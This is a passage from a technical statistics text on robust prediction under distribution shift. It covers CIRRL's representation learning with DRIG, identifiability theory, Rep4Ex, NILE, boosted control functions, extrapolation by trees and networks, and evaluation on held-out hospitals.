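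A network can also minimise the combined objective, but DRIG's part of the guarantee no longer applies. Exact fits are a problem here too, because the synthetic-environment penalty depends on squared errors and is zero when the errors are zero.

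## Learning a representation first to obtain a nonlinear guarantee

The linear proof works for any features that shift additively, but kernel features and tree leaves generally do not shift this way. Sola and colleagues designed CIRRL (Causality-Inspired Robustness via Representation Learning) to learn features that do. CIRRL then fits a linear rule to those features using DRIG. To their knowledge, CIRRL is the first causality-inspired method for nonlinear models with a finite-radius guarantee.

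### The latent model

CIRRL assumes that a function φ* turns the d inputs X into k ≤ d latent variables Z = φ*(X), which follow a linear structural equation model together with the outcome:

(Z, Y) = B (Z, Y) + ε + δₑ

The shift δₑ of environment e may be random but must be independent of the noise ε. One environment, the reference, has no shift. At test time a new shift v replaces δₑ, while B and φ* stay the same.

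For a simple case, take the worked example from the linear theory with β = 1, but hide its input behind an exponential:

Z = v + H + ε_Z, Y = Z + H + ε_Y, X = exp(Z)

Adding 1 to Z multiplies X by about 2.7, so the shift is additive in Z but not in X.

### Step one: the autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder φ̂ compresses X to k numbers, and the decoder reconstructs X from them. CIRRL's decoder also receives random noise, so it can produce a distribution of reconstructions. Its loss is

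L_rec = E‖X − X̂‖ − ½ E‖X̂ − X̂′‖

where X̂ and X̂′ are two reconstructions from the same encoder output with independent noise. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards spread. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the encoder discards all information. A decoder that always outputs 0 has loss 1, and one that outputs 1 or −1 at random has loss 1 − ½ = 0.5. If the encoder keeps the sign, the loss can fall to 0.

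A third network encourages the features to follow a Gaussian mixture, with one component per environment. It takes the environment label and standard normal noise, and outputs a Gaussian vector G whose mean and covariance depend on the environment. Its loss is

L_Gauss = E‖φ̂(X) − G‖ − ½ E‖G − G′‖

where G and G′ are independent draws for the environment that X came from. Training minimises L_rec + αL_Gauss over all three networks, with α = 0.1 in the experiments. The encoder never sees the outcome, so with too few latent variables it may drop a feature that matters for Y but contributes little to X.

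### Step two: the robust linear fit

The second step subtracts the reference environment's means from the features and the outcome. It then fits the rule bᵀφ̂(X) with DRIG, which minimises the reference environment's risk plus γ times the average excess risk in the other environments, weighted by ωₑ. The solution has a closed form, so an analyst can try many values of γ without retraining the networks.

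### The exact worst-case risk

The first theoretical result assumes that the learned features equal the true ones up to an affine map, φ̂(x) = Nφ*(x) + m with N invertible. For every b, the DRIG objective then equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v that are independent of ε and satisfy

E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ Σₑ ωₑ E[δₑδₑᵀ]

The proof is the same as in the linear case, because the residual is again a fixed linear combination of ε + v. It does not require Gaussian distributions.

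A linear rule can undo the affine error. Centring removes m, and bᵀNφ* is a linear rule in the true features with coefficients Nᵀb. Since N is invertible, both sets of features allow the same prediction rules, and optimising the objective gives the same one.

In the example, suppose half the data come from an environment where Z shifts with mean square 2. With γ = 7, the guarantee covers shifts with mean square up to 7 × ½ × 2 = 7. The best rule is (10/9) log x, and its worst-case risk is 1.89. If the encoder returns 2 log x + 3 instead of log x, centring removes the 3, the coefficient becomes 5/9 and the predictions stay the same. A ridge or lasso penalty on b would make the predictions depend on how the encoder scales the features.

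### When no other function does better

The second result compares CIRRL with all square-integrable functions of X, not only those linear in the features. It adds two assumptions. The noise and the shift must have elliptical distributions, meaning linear transformations of rotationally symmetric ones plus a constant, such as Gaussians. The mean shift must also satisfy

E[v] = ΣMᵀα for some vector α

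where Σ is the covariance matrix of ε + v and M consists of the first k rows of (I − B)⁻¹. The fitted rule then has the smallest worst-case risk of all these functions. This is because the conditional mean of an elliptical vector, given linear combinations of its components, is itself affine in those combinations. The condition on E[v] removes the intercept.

Sola and colleagues interpret the mean condition as requiring that the shift affect the outcome, on average, only through the latent variables. With hidden confounding, however, a shift that acts only through the latent variables can violate the condition. If a fixed shift t acts on Z alone in the example, the best prediction is 1.5Z − 0.5t, whose intercept violates the condition. To satisfy it, the shift would also have to add t/2 directly to the outcome.

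However, the result needs these conditions for only one shift. Any zero-mean shift whose E[vvᵀ] equals the upper limit is the worst case for every b. If the noise is Gaussian, one can choose a Gaussian shift of this kind, and the best function under it is linear in the true features. No function can therefore have a lower worst-case risk than the fitted rule, whatever the means and shapes of the other shifts in the set. This argument also fills a gap in the published proof, which shows that a linear rule is best for each shift separately but not that a single linear rule is best in the worst case.

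The result is less secure for non-Gaussian noise, because the proof requires ε + v to be elliptical, and the sum of two independent elliptical vectors usually is not. In the example, if v has heavy tails and the other terms are Gaussian, a very large Z almost certainly comes from v and gives little information about H, so the best prediction under that shift is nonlinear in Z.

### What makes the features recoverable

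Both results depend on recovering the latent variables up to an affine map, which is called affine identifiability. Sola and colleagues take the conditions for it from earlier work. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) studies piecewise affine decoders, such as ReLU networks, with latent variables that follow a Gaussian mixture.

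Sola and colleagues cite a version of Kivva and colleagues' theorem that needs only a weak form of injectivity but identifies only the distribution of the latent variables. That is not enough for CIRRL. For example, if two latent variables are independent standard normals, rotating every point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves their joint distribution but makes a linear rule in the old coordinates nonlinear in the new ones. CIRRL needs the stronger version, in which Kivva and colleagues prove that the decoder itself is identifiable up to an affine map if it is also continuous and injective.

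A second approach, from *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), applies when the true and fitted decoders are polynomials of the same degree p. The decoder's coefficient matrix must have full column rank, which makes every power and product of the latent variables z, up to degree p, a linear function of X. The learned features are then polynomials in z. They must be affine, because if a feature contained z², its p-th power would have degree 2p, but X contains only terms up to degree p in z.

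Environment labels can make such restrictions on the decoder unnecessary. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume only a smooth, invertible decoder, Gaussian latent variables and a fixed shift cₑ in each environment. A short calculation shows why this works. Scale the latent variables so that they are standard normal in the reference environment. The ratio of the densities of X in environment e and the reference is then

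log pₑ(x)/p₀(x) = cₑᵀz − ½‖cₑ‖²

The decoder changes volume by the same factor in both densities, so this factor cancels in their log-ratio, leaving an affine function of z. With k linearly independent shifts, which require at least k environments besides the reference, these log-ratios determine z up to an affine map.

If the environments shift in fewer directions, recovery can fail. For example, with three latent variables and shifts only along the first, rotating the other two by an angle that depends on the first leaves the distribution in every environment unchanged. CIRRL also allows random shifts that change the covariance of the latent variables, but the theorem does not cover them because they make the log ratio quadratic in z.

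### When recovery is only approximate

No result for CIRRL bounds the worst-case risk when the features are slightly wrong. In the example, suppose the encoder returns z + 0.05(z² − 2), where z = log x. In the reference environment, a linear function of this feature explains 99% of the variance of the true latent variable. If the coefficient stays at 10/9, the encoder's error raises the risk with no shift only from 1.80 to 1.83. At squared shift 7, it raises the risk from 1.89 to 2.01 when the shift is positive and to 2.47 when it is negative. As in the quadratic counterexample, the worst case over all random shifts in the set is infinite, because the squared error now contains v⁴.

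We can still bound how much the encoder's error raises the worst-case risk. Let κ² be the largest mean squared difference, over the shift set, between the rule's predictions and those it would make with exact features. By the triangle inequality, the square root of the worst-case risk is at most κ larger than it would be with exact features. But κ depends on the encoder's accuracy on shifted data, which the training loss does not measure.

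Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) argue in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that the theorems for piecewise affine and polynomial decoders are brittle. These theorems exclude the distance-dependent rotation, but functions in both classes can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The data then look almost the same with and without the rotation. To illustrate, they generated data with such a decoder and started training an autoencoder from the true solution. Training moved the autoencoder away from that solution to a simpler representation. Their example has only one environment. Labelled environments would help, because a rotation that preserves the reference distribution generally distorts shifted ones.

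They also prove that if the decoder nearly preserves small distances, the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map and a small error. The result assumes that the latent variables have bounded support, so it does not control the error after a shift moves them outside that support.

Some of CIRRL's assumptions leave traces in the training data:

| Assumption | Possible check | What remains unknown |
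|---|---|---|
| The reference environment has no shift | The second moments of the learned features and outcome are smallest there in every direction | Whether it is truly undisturbed |
| Shifts are additive in the latent variables | For fixed shifts, the features have the same covariance in every environment | Whether a new shift is additive |
| The inputs determine the latent variables and the decoder is suitable | Reconstruction error is near zero on held-out data | Whether the true decoder belongs to the required class |
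| The latent dimension is known | The loss stops falling beyond some k | The true k, if the loss keeps falling gradually |
| The features are right up to an affine map | Repeated training runs agree up to an affine map | Whether all runs share the same error |
| The outcome is linear in the latent variables | With Gaussian noise, a flexible regression on the features does no better than a linear one within each environment | Whether this continues outside the training range |

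Kivva and colleagues compared the latent variables from ten training runs on images of handwritten digits. The average correlation between runs was 0.91 to 0.94 by a lenient measure, but only about 0.7 by a strict one. CIRRL's guarantee also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and Sola and colleagues give no finite-sample bound.

### Simulations and gene data

Sola and colleagues simulate one reference and four shifted environments with 2,000 observations each. A polynomial decoder turns two latent variables into ten observed inputs. The loss fell sharply between one and two latent dimensions and then levelled off, which correctly suggests k = 2. The second moments of the test shift equal the upper limit of the shift set for γ = 10. CIRRL had lower error than two neural networks, one trained by ordinary risk minimisation and one with the IRM penalty. Its error rose again when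 γ was too large, as the theory predicts for a shift of limited size.

The simulation does not show that CIRRL needed a nonlinear encoder, because the comparison includes no linear method. The decoder satisfies the rank condition in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, under which the latent variables are linear functions of the ten inputs, so a linear rule on those inputs could make the same predictions as the best rule on the true latent variables. Neither identifiability theorem covers this experiment exactly, because the true decoder is a polynomial and the fitted one is a neural network.

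In the misspecified case, the test data follow a chi-squared distribution, which is not elliptical. CIRRL still did well compared with the two networks, and Sola and colleagues suggest that the elliptical assumption could probably be relaxed. But the guarantee on the exact worst-case risk doesn't require that assumption. It also covers chi-squared shifts, as long as the latent model holds and the second moments stay within the limit. The test therefore provides little evidence about the second result, on the best of all functions.

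The single-cell study used the training data and prediction task of the earlier DRIG experiments, with 11,485 reference cells and 100 to 500 cells for each of the ten interventions. CIRRL generally had lower error than both networks, especially for larger γ, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10. The loss did not show a clear choice of latent dimension, so Sola and colleagues recommend three or four, slightly beyond the most visible bend in the loss curve.

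The study also has no linear baseline. Linear DRIG clearly beat pooled least squares in Yang and colleagues' experiments on these genes, so CIRRL's advantage over the networks may come from the DRIG penalty rather than the learned features. Fitting DRIG directly to the nine input genes and evaluating it on the same test environments would separate the two effects.

### Predicting the effect of an unseen intervention: Rep4Ex

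CIRRL fits one rule for all shifts in a set, without knowing which will occur. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study a different task, which they call Rep4Ex. An analyst knows the new value a* of an action variable A, such as a dose, and wants the average outcome if someone sets A to it. The value may lie outside the training range. They assume

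Z = M₀A + V, X = g₀(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U

where A is independent of the noise (V, U). V and U may be correlated, which allows hidden confounding. The function ℓ may be nonlinear, whereas CIRRL requires an outcome that is linear in the latent variables. In return, the action must affect the outcome only through Z, and CIRRL's shifts may also act on the outcome directly.

The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes the mean of the features φ(X), given A, to be linear in A. The penalty is the kernel moment penalty that Zhang and colleagues used for instrumental variables.
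2. Regress φ(X) on A. The residuals V̂ estimate the latent noise up to a linear map.
3. Fit the outcome as ν(φ(X)) + ψ(V̂), where ψ absorbs the hidden confounding.
4. Shift the features to the new action by adding V̂ to their predicted mean at a*. Average ν over the training sample's values of V̂, then correct the constant so that ν matches the mean outcome in training.

The linearity penalty identifies the features. Suppose Z = A + V with standard normal V, and the encoder returns z + cz². The mean of the feature given A = a is a + c(a² + 1), which is linear in a only if c = 0. More generally, only affine functions of z incur no penalty, provided that V has a density satisfying some regularity conditions, A varies over a continuous range, and the encoder and decoder are smooth and invertible. As in CIRRL, an affine error is harmless because ν can compensate for it.

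Hospital labels do not meet these conditions. If A takes only the values 0 and 1, every encoder's mean feature is linear in A, so the penalty has no effect.

Extrapolation is possible because V can take any value, so every value of Z can occur in training even if A covers only a short interval. A new action changes how often each value occurs, and in finite samples the relevant values may be very rare. In simulations with 10,000 observations and ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin z, predictions outside the training range of A improved as that range grew from ±0.2 to ±1.2. In other simulations with 2, 4 and 10 latent variables, training actions lay between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and test actions between −3 and −1. The method had much lower error than a network that predicted Y from A alone, without access to X, and about the same error as a version given the true latent variables.

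The method also assumes that X has no measurement noise, although it still extrapolated well in simulations with moderate noise. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) also learns the latent variables with an autoencoder, but it allows noisy inputs and considers interventions on the latent variables themselves.

For discrete interventions, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one can predict the distribution of X under a new combination of interventions if its label vector is a linear combination of those seen in training. For example, data on two separate gene knockouts can determine the effect of both together if their latent effects are additive. They tested their autoencoder on two datasets of pairwise gene interventions, with about 88,600 and 22,800 cells. It beat earlier deep-learning methods but did only about as well as its linear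 version, which adds the effects directly in the measured gene expression. They suggest that the high noise in such data may explain why the nonlinear representation did not help.

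## Predicting for inputs outside the training range

A strong shift usually moves inputs to values that are rare or absent in the training data. Suppose the input is X = A + ε_X, where the anchor A and the noise ε_X are independent standard normals in training. About 2 in 1,000 training inputs exceed 4. If the anchor equals 4 at test time, half of the inputs exceed 4. This anchor value is at the edge of the shift set for γ = 16.

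A linear rule has one coefficient per input, so if the system is linear, data from a narrow range determine the rule everywhere. A flexible rule needs data wherever it has to predict. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, which is less than the noise in most datasets. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

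### Generalisation as a minimax problem

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, studied when training data can determine a robust prediction rule at all. Their model is

X = g(A) + h(H, ε_X), Y = f(X) + ξ

where f is the causal function and ξ has mean zero and depends on the hidden confounder H and on noise. The anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs. An intervention replaces the equation for X or for A, and leaves f and the distribution of ξ unchanged.

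The aim is to find a function with the smallest worst-case risk over a given set of interventions. Several models can produce the same training distribution but respond differently to an intervention. Generalisation is therefore possible only if, for any tolerance, there is a single function whose worst-case risk in every model that fits the training distribution is within that tolerance of the minimum for that model.

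The causal function f has risk Var(ξ) under every intervention, because its residual is ξ. Another function f + d has risk

Var(ξ) − 2E[ξ d(X)] + E[d(X)²]

If an intervention makes X independent of H, as randomising a treatment would, the middle term is zero and no function does better than f. If the set contains even one such intervention, f is worst-case optimal. For linear functions, f is also worst-case optimal if the set contains shifts with unlimited variance in every direction.

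Shifts of limited size leave the confounding in place, so another function can predict better than f, such as the linear function with coefficient β + 1/9 in the worked example from the linear theory. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the predictions of any such function differ from those of f by at most 4Var(ξ) in mean square. This bound is loose. In the worked example it is 8, but the actual mean squared difference is 0.11 when the squared shift is 7.

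### Two impossibility results

Suppose f may be any continuous function and interventions on the inputs X can move them into a region outside the training range. Then for every prediction rule and every number C, there is a model with the same training distribution under which the rule's worst-case risk is at least C above the best possible.

The proof constructs this model. Let f̄ be the prediction rule, and let B be a region outside the training range that X enters with probability p under some intervention. Define a new causal function that equals f on the training range and f̄ + c on B, with a continuous join between them. The training distribution doesn't change, because X never enters B in training. Under the intervention, the error of f̄ on B is c + ξ, so its risk is at least

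pc² − 2c√(p Var(ξ))

This grows without limit as c increases. The new causal function has risk Var(ξ), so the gap between f̄ and the best rule can be arbitrarily large.

The theorem holds even for an analyst who knows f exactly on the training range, so a larger sample, a better network or a different γ cannot overcome it. A flexible model may still work in a new hospital, but the analyst cannot tell from the training data alone whether it will.

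The second result concerns interventions on the anchors when f is known to be linear but g, the effect of the anchors on the inputs, may be any continuous function. With hidden confounding, no rule is close to optimal for every possible g, because an anchor value outside the training range can move the inputs by any amount. In the worked example, the coefficient β + 1/9 has risk 1.89 if the new anchor value moves the input by √7, and 12.9 if it moves the input by 30. The causal coefficient has risk 2 in both cases, so it is better only for the larger movement.

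An unseen hospital poses the same problem, because hospital labels don't show where a new hospital's inputs lie. Linear anchor regression avoids both results by assuming that f and g are linear and by stating its guarantee for shifts of a given size.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation to interventions on the inputs is possible if the training distribution determines f on the training range and any two functions in the chosen class that agree on that range agree everywhere. The result assumes either that every intervention only shifts the inputs without changing the confounding, or that at least one intervention removes the confounding. For interventions on the anchors, g must also be known at the new anchor values.

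Linear combinations of fixed features, such as all quadratic functions, meet the second condition if the features are linearly independent on the training range. So do differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside that range. But the condition concerns only exact agreement between functions. A class that contains the sine function and ninth-degree polynomials satisfies it, even though no realistic sample from −π to π would be enough to distinguish sine from a ninth-degree polynomial that closely approximates it there.

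A limit on the slope gives an approximate guarantee. If no function in the class is steeper than K, two functions that agree on the training range differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. If at least one intervention removes the confounding, the excess worst-case risk is at most

4K²δ² + 4Kδ√Var(ξ)

With K = 2 and Var(ξ) = 1, this is 0.96 at a distance of 0.1 and 8 at a distance of 0.5, so it is informative only close to the training data.

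The method NILE fits a smooth spline on the training range and extends it in a straight line beyond each end, using the spline's slope at that end. Apart from smoothing penalties, its objective is the anchor loss with γ = 1 + λ and spline functions of A as the anchors. NILE chooses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are unrelated to the anchor.

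In simulations with 200 observations and one input, NILE had much lower worst-case error under strong interventions than a nonparametric instrumental-variables method, which was slightly better inside the training range. The average λ rose from 0.015 without confounding to 5.1 with the strongest confounding. However, every true function in these simulations was linear outside the central 90% of the training inputs, as NILE assumes. The consistency proof also requires at least as many distinct anchor values as spline functions. The experiments used 50 spline functions, so an analyst whose anchor is a hospital label would need at least 50 hospitals or a much simpler spline.

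### Boosted control functions

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, do not require the data to identify f. With A for the anchors, their model is

X = M₀A + V, Y = f₀(X) + U

where (U, V) is independent of A, but U and V may be correlated through hidden confounders. Bühlmann's nonlinear anchor model can take this form if the anchors' direct effect on the outcome is a linear function of their effect on the inputs. The function f₀ then absorbs the direct effect, so it need not be causal.

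The control variable V = X − M₀A is the part of the inputs that the anchors do not explain. Write c(V) = E[U | V] for what it reveals about the outcome's noise. Then

E[Y | X, V] = f₀(X) + c(V)

At test time there are no anchors, so V is unknown. But some combinations of the inputs may not respond to the anchors. Let the columns of R span these directions, so that RᵀM₀ = 0 and RᵀX = RᵀV. The boosted control function (BCF) is

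f*(x) = f₀(x) + E[c(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx]

The function f* adds to f₀ what can be inferred about the confounding from the directions that the anchors do not affect. If the anchors affect every direction, there is nothing to add and f* = f₀.

For example, let all variables on the right be independent standard normals in

X₁ = A + H + ε₁, X₂ = H + ε₂, Y = f₀(X₁) + H + ε_Y

Only X₁ depends on the anchor, and E[H | X₂] = X₂/2, so the BCF is f₀(x₁) + x₂/2. The table compares it with other rules of the form f₀(x₁) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ when the anchor is fixed at t. The column for t² = 1 also gives the training risk.

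| Rule | b₁, b₂ | t² = 1 | t² = 7 | t² = 16 | t² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.20, 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 5.36 |
| Anchor loss, γ = 7 | 0.06, 0.47 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| BCF | 0, 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| f₀ alone | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The estimation procedure has four steps:

1. Regress the inputs on the anchors to estimate M₀ and its rank. The residuals estimate V, and the directions that the anchors leave unchanged give R.
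2. Regress the outcome on V̂ to obtain a first estimate ĉ.
3. Regress Y − ĉ(V̂) on X to obtain f̂, then Y − f̂(X) on V̂ to update ĉ, and repeat.
4. Regress ĉ(V̂) on RᵀX and add the result to f̂.

Steps 2 to 4 can use any regression method, including boosted trees and neural networks. The data may not determine f₀ and c separately. For example, suppose X₁ = A + V₁, X₂ = A + V₂, f₀(X) = X₁ and c(V) = V₁. Then X₁ + V₁ equals (2X₁ − X₂) + V₂, so the regression could return either pair of functions. Both pairs lead to the same BCF, because their versions of f₀ differ only by X₁ − X₂, which the anchor does not affect.

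With hospital labels, identifying the BCF requires a linear c, input distributions that differ only by a shift, and enough overlap between hospitals. Gnecco and colleagues show why overlap matters with an example. Let X = A + V and Y = V + U, where A is −1 or 1, and U and V are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Inputs below 0 come from one hospital and inputs above 0 from the other, so a flexible rule can infer the hospital and recover V exactly. Its residual is U in both hospitals, and its risk is 1/3, half the risk of predicting 0. If the rule is constant outside the training range, its risk at A = 3 is 1.67, while predicting 0 still has risk 0.67.

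### What the BCF theorem guarantees

The theorem states that the BCF has the smallest worst-case risk of all functions in the chosen class. It requires the model above and two further conditions:

- **Extrapolation.** Functions in the class that agree on the training distribution also agree on every test distribution.
- **Strong shifts.** The set includes shifts under which the inputs reveal almost nothing about c(V) beyond what RᵀX reveals. This holds if the anchors can be Gaussian with arbitrarily large variance and either (U, V) is Gaussian or c is bounded and V has a density.

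The residual of the BCF is U − E[c(V) | RᵀV], which does not contain A, so the BCF has the same risk under every shift. As the shifts grow, the best rule for each shift approaches the BCF, so no function can have a lower worst-case risk. In the example, the optimal coefficient on X₁ tends to zero as the variance of A grows.

This differs from a finite-radius guarantee, which is tailored to shifts up to a stated size. The BCF has no parameter for the size of the shift, and it is optimal only when very strong shifts are possible. In the example, its training error is 0.10 higher than that of ordinary regression. If squared shifts never exceed 7, the rule with γ = 7 is slightly better at every shift, provided f₀ is known.

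If the training anchors are Gaussian, every input value has positive density, so the extrapolation condition holds for any class of functions. But a sample of 1,000 patients still covers a limited range of inputs, and the theorem does not bound the error of a forest or a network fitted to that sample.

### Evidence for boosted control functions

In the main simulation, Gnecco and colleagues used ten inputs, five anchors and 1,000 training observations, and increased the anchors' standard deviation up to tenfold at test time. The error of the BCF, fitted with random forests and a linear c, stayed nearly constant, close to the theoretical optimum and below the error of the true f₀. When the anchors moved the inputs in many directions, an ordinary random forest was more accurate than the BCF without a shift. It was much less accurate under strong shifts.

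However, the simulation is an easy test of extrapolation because the function f₀ was a small decision tree with all its splits between −2 and 2. It was therefore constant outside the training range, as a forest's predictions are.

The second test used house values in 20,640 Californian census areas, with latitude and longitude as anchors and boosted trees as the regression method. The models were trained on some regions and tested on the others. The BCF had lower error than ordinary boosting in three of the splits, including training in the north and testing in the south, and similar error in the rest. Part of the gain may come from regularisation, because f̂ used half the learning rate of the ordinary model.

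### Linear models, trees and networks

Predictions outside the training range depend on the assumptions built into each model class. Tree ensembles predict a constant far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, with a slope that depends on the direction and the training data.

Outside the training range, networks with tanh activations tend towards a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a network with GELU activations diverged in both directions. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and its shape, flat on one side and linear on the other, suggests that the network would instead level off in one direction.

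Suppose Y = X² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, without noise or confounding, and the new input is 4. Suppose also that the flexible models fit the training data perfectly and that the ReLU network continues past 2 with the slope it has there. The table shows the prediction minus the true value for three true functions that are identical on the training range.

| Model | Prediction at 4 | Truth stays quadratic (16) | Truth continues straight (12) | Truth levels off (4) |
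|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 7.3 | −8.7 | −4.7 | 3.3 |
| Trees | 4 | −12 | −8 | 0 |
| ReLU network | 12 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| Quadratic regression | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The last three models have identical training errors, and each is exactly right for one of the three truths. Linear regression fits the training data worse and is never exactly right, but its largest error is smaller than the trees'.

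One can also report an interval instead of a single prediction. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews work by Pfister and Bühlmann, who assume that a derivative of the regression function stays within the limits seen in training. In the example, the slope lies between 0 and 4 in training, which gives an interval from 4 to 12 at the new input. If the function stays quadratic, its true value there is 16, which is outside the interval. Bounding the second derivative, which is always 2, gives exactly 16. The choice of derivative is again an assumption about values nobody has observed. The bounds also apply to the mean of Y given X, which changes when a shift alters the role of a hidden confounder.

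Subject knowledge can justify such an assumption. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), flexible models did well within the training domain but failed outside it, whereas linear models with a calibrated value among their inputs reproduced the benchmark exactly. The representation methods of Sola and colleagues and of Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues try to learn suitable features from the data, but also rely on assumptions about how those features shift.

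### Are constant predictions cautious?

Londschien and colleagues defend trees' constant predictions outside the training range as conservative, but concede that a linear model that diverges under a shift does so "correctly, if the model is true".

Outside the training range, predicting a constant has a lower squared error than continuing the line exactly when the outcome rises, on average, less than half as steeply as it did at the edge. Let b > 0 be the slope at the edge and b′ the average slope from there to a new input at distance d. Continuing the line gives the squared error (b − b′)²d², and predicting a constant gives b′²d², which is smaller exactly when b′ < b/2.

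This is plausible for many medical measurements. If a hospital records creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, its values are about 88 times as large for equally ill patients, so b′ is close to zero. A linear rule would multiply the recording error by its coefficient, while a tree treats these patients like those with the highest values in training. For yes-or-no outcomes, a score that keeps rising also produces near-certain predictions, which the log-likelihood penalizes heavily when they are wrong.

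If the linear trend is real, the constant prediction is badly biased, as the forests' predictions were in Bühlmann's simulation. With a true slope of 1, the constant prediction has a squared error of 100 at a distance of 10. At the same distance, a linear fit whose slope has a standard error of 0.1 has an expected squared error of about 1.

Constant predictions therefore stay moderate, but their errors can still grow without limit. They are reasonable when extreme inputs are likely to be recording errors or when the outcome is known to level off. A model with a linear part, such as Bühlmann's combination of a linear model and a forest, is better when there is good reason to expect a trend to continue.

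*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes an intermediate approach. Near the training data in a leaf, the model predicts the leaf's mean. Further away, it switches smoothly to a Gaussian process, which can follow a local trend for some distance before returning to a prior guess. The model's reported uncertainty grows with that distance, so a doctor could at least see which predictions are for patients far from any in the training data.

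## Testing a nonlinear anchor model on new environments

No theorem connects γ to the error of most nonlinear models in a new hospital, so the effect of γ has to be measured on hospitals left out of the training data. A random split of the patients cannot show this, because it puts every hospital in both the training and the test data, which makes ordinary regression (γ = 1) the best choice by construction.

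### Holding out whole environments

A test that imitates the intended use has five steps:

1. Before fitting anything, set aside a few environments that should differ from the rest for known reasons, such as a children's hospital among general ones.
2. Hold out each remaining environment in turn and train on the others.
3. Choose γ and the other settings within the training environments, again by holding out one of them at a time.
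4. Fit a linear and a nonlinear model, each with γ = 1 and with the chosen γ, and tune all four equally carefully.
5. Report the error in every held-out environment as well as the average.

Step 3 chooses γ by holding out whole environments, which departs from a common practice. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the standard protocol of DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks. The protocol reserves 20% of each training environment for validation and keeps the version of the model with the best average accuracy there. This keeps target data out of the selection, but it would nearly always choose a γ close to 1, because the validation data come from the training environments. Holding out whole environments takes little more computation. With six hospitals, each value of γ needs 15 fits, one for each pair of hospitals left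 out.

Equal tuning in step 4 matters because the expected gains are small. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed compared 14 algorithms under one protocol and found that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Fitting all four models also separates the effect of the penalty from that of flexibility. If the linear anchor model does as well as the nonlinear one, the linear model is the better choice because it at least has a guarantee under its own assumptions.

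Researchers must choose the environments in step 1 before anyone sees the errors, because picking environments where ordinary regression fails favours any robust method. Knowledge of the patients and the recording systems is usually enough to make the choice. *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022) instead looks for a principled, model-based way to identify out-of-distribution hospitals in a US intensive-care database.

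### Shifted hospitals and noisy hospitals

The anchor penalty targets a hospital's mean residual and not its noise, so comparing models by their largest error can mislead. In this invented example, one held-out hospital is shifted and the other is noisy:

| Hospital | γ | Mean residual | Residual variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Shifted | 7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
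| Noisy | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Noisy | 7 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The largest error is higher with γ = 7, although the error in the shifted hospital is 22% lower. A fairer comparison subtracts from each hospital's error the error of a model trained on that hospital's own patients. If these models have errors of 0.38 and 1.18, γ = 7 lowers the largest excess error from 0.27 to 0.13. Londschien cautions that subtracting a fixed reference like this removes noise in the outcome, but not variance that depends on the prediction rule, for instance when one hospital measures the inputs less precisely.

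### Plotting residuals against the anchor

For a continuous anchor such as age or year, plotting held-out residuals against the anchor can reveal curved dependence that the anchor loss misses. In the quadratic counterexample, the mean residual 0.1(a² − 1) would form a U shape. If the outcome noise has variance 1, regressing 500 held-out residuals on a² gives an expected t-statistic of about 3, so a moderate sample is enough to detect the problem.

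For hospital labels, the plot shows one mean per hospital, and each mean needs an error bar. With 25 patients in a hospital and a residual standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.12. Repeated measurements of one patient are not independent, so the standard error should be calculated with the patient as the unit.

A second plot shows the residual variance for each hospital. A hospital's variance can be higher because its outcomes are noisier or because the nonlinear model is wrong in a region where that hospital has many patients. The second explanation is more likely if a model trained on the hospital's own patients has a much smaller residual variance.

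### Inputs outside the training range

The simplest range check is whether each input lies between its training minimum and maximum. *TabularMath* (2026) uses this rule and reports accuracy separately for test cases inside and outside the range. With many inputs, cases can often fall outside the range even when the environment is unchanged. For example, with 1,000 training patients and 150 independent inputs, about 26% of new patients from the same hospitals would fall outside the range of at least one input. The share at a new hospital should therefore be compared with the share among held-out patients from the training hospitals.

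A stricter rule counts a patient as in range only if the inputs lie in the convex hull of the training data, meaning they are a weighted average of training patients' inputs. This rule is useless with many inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that almost every new observation then lies outside the hull, even without a shift, unless the sample size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

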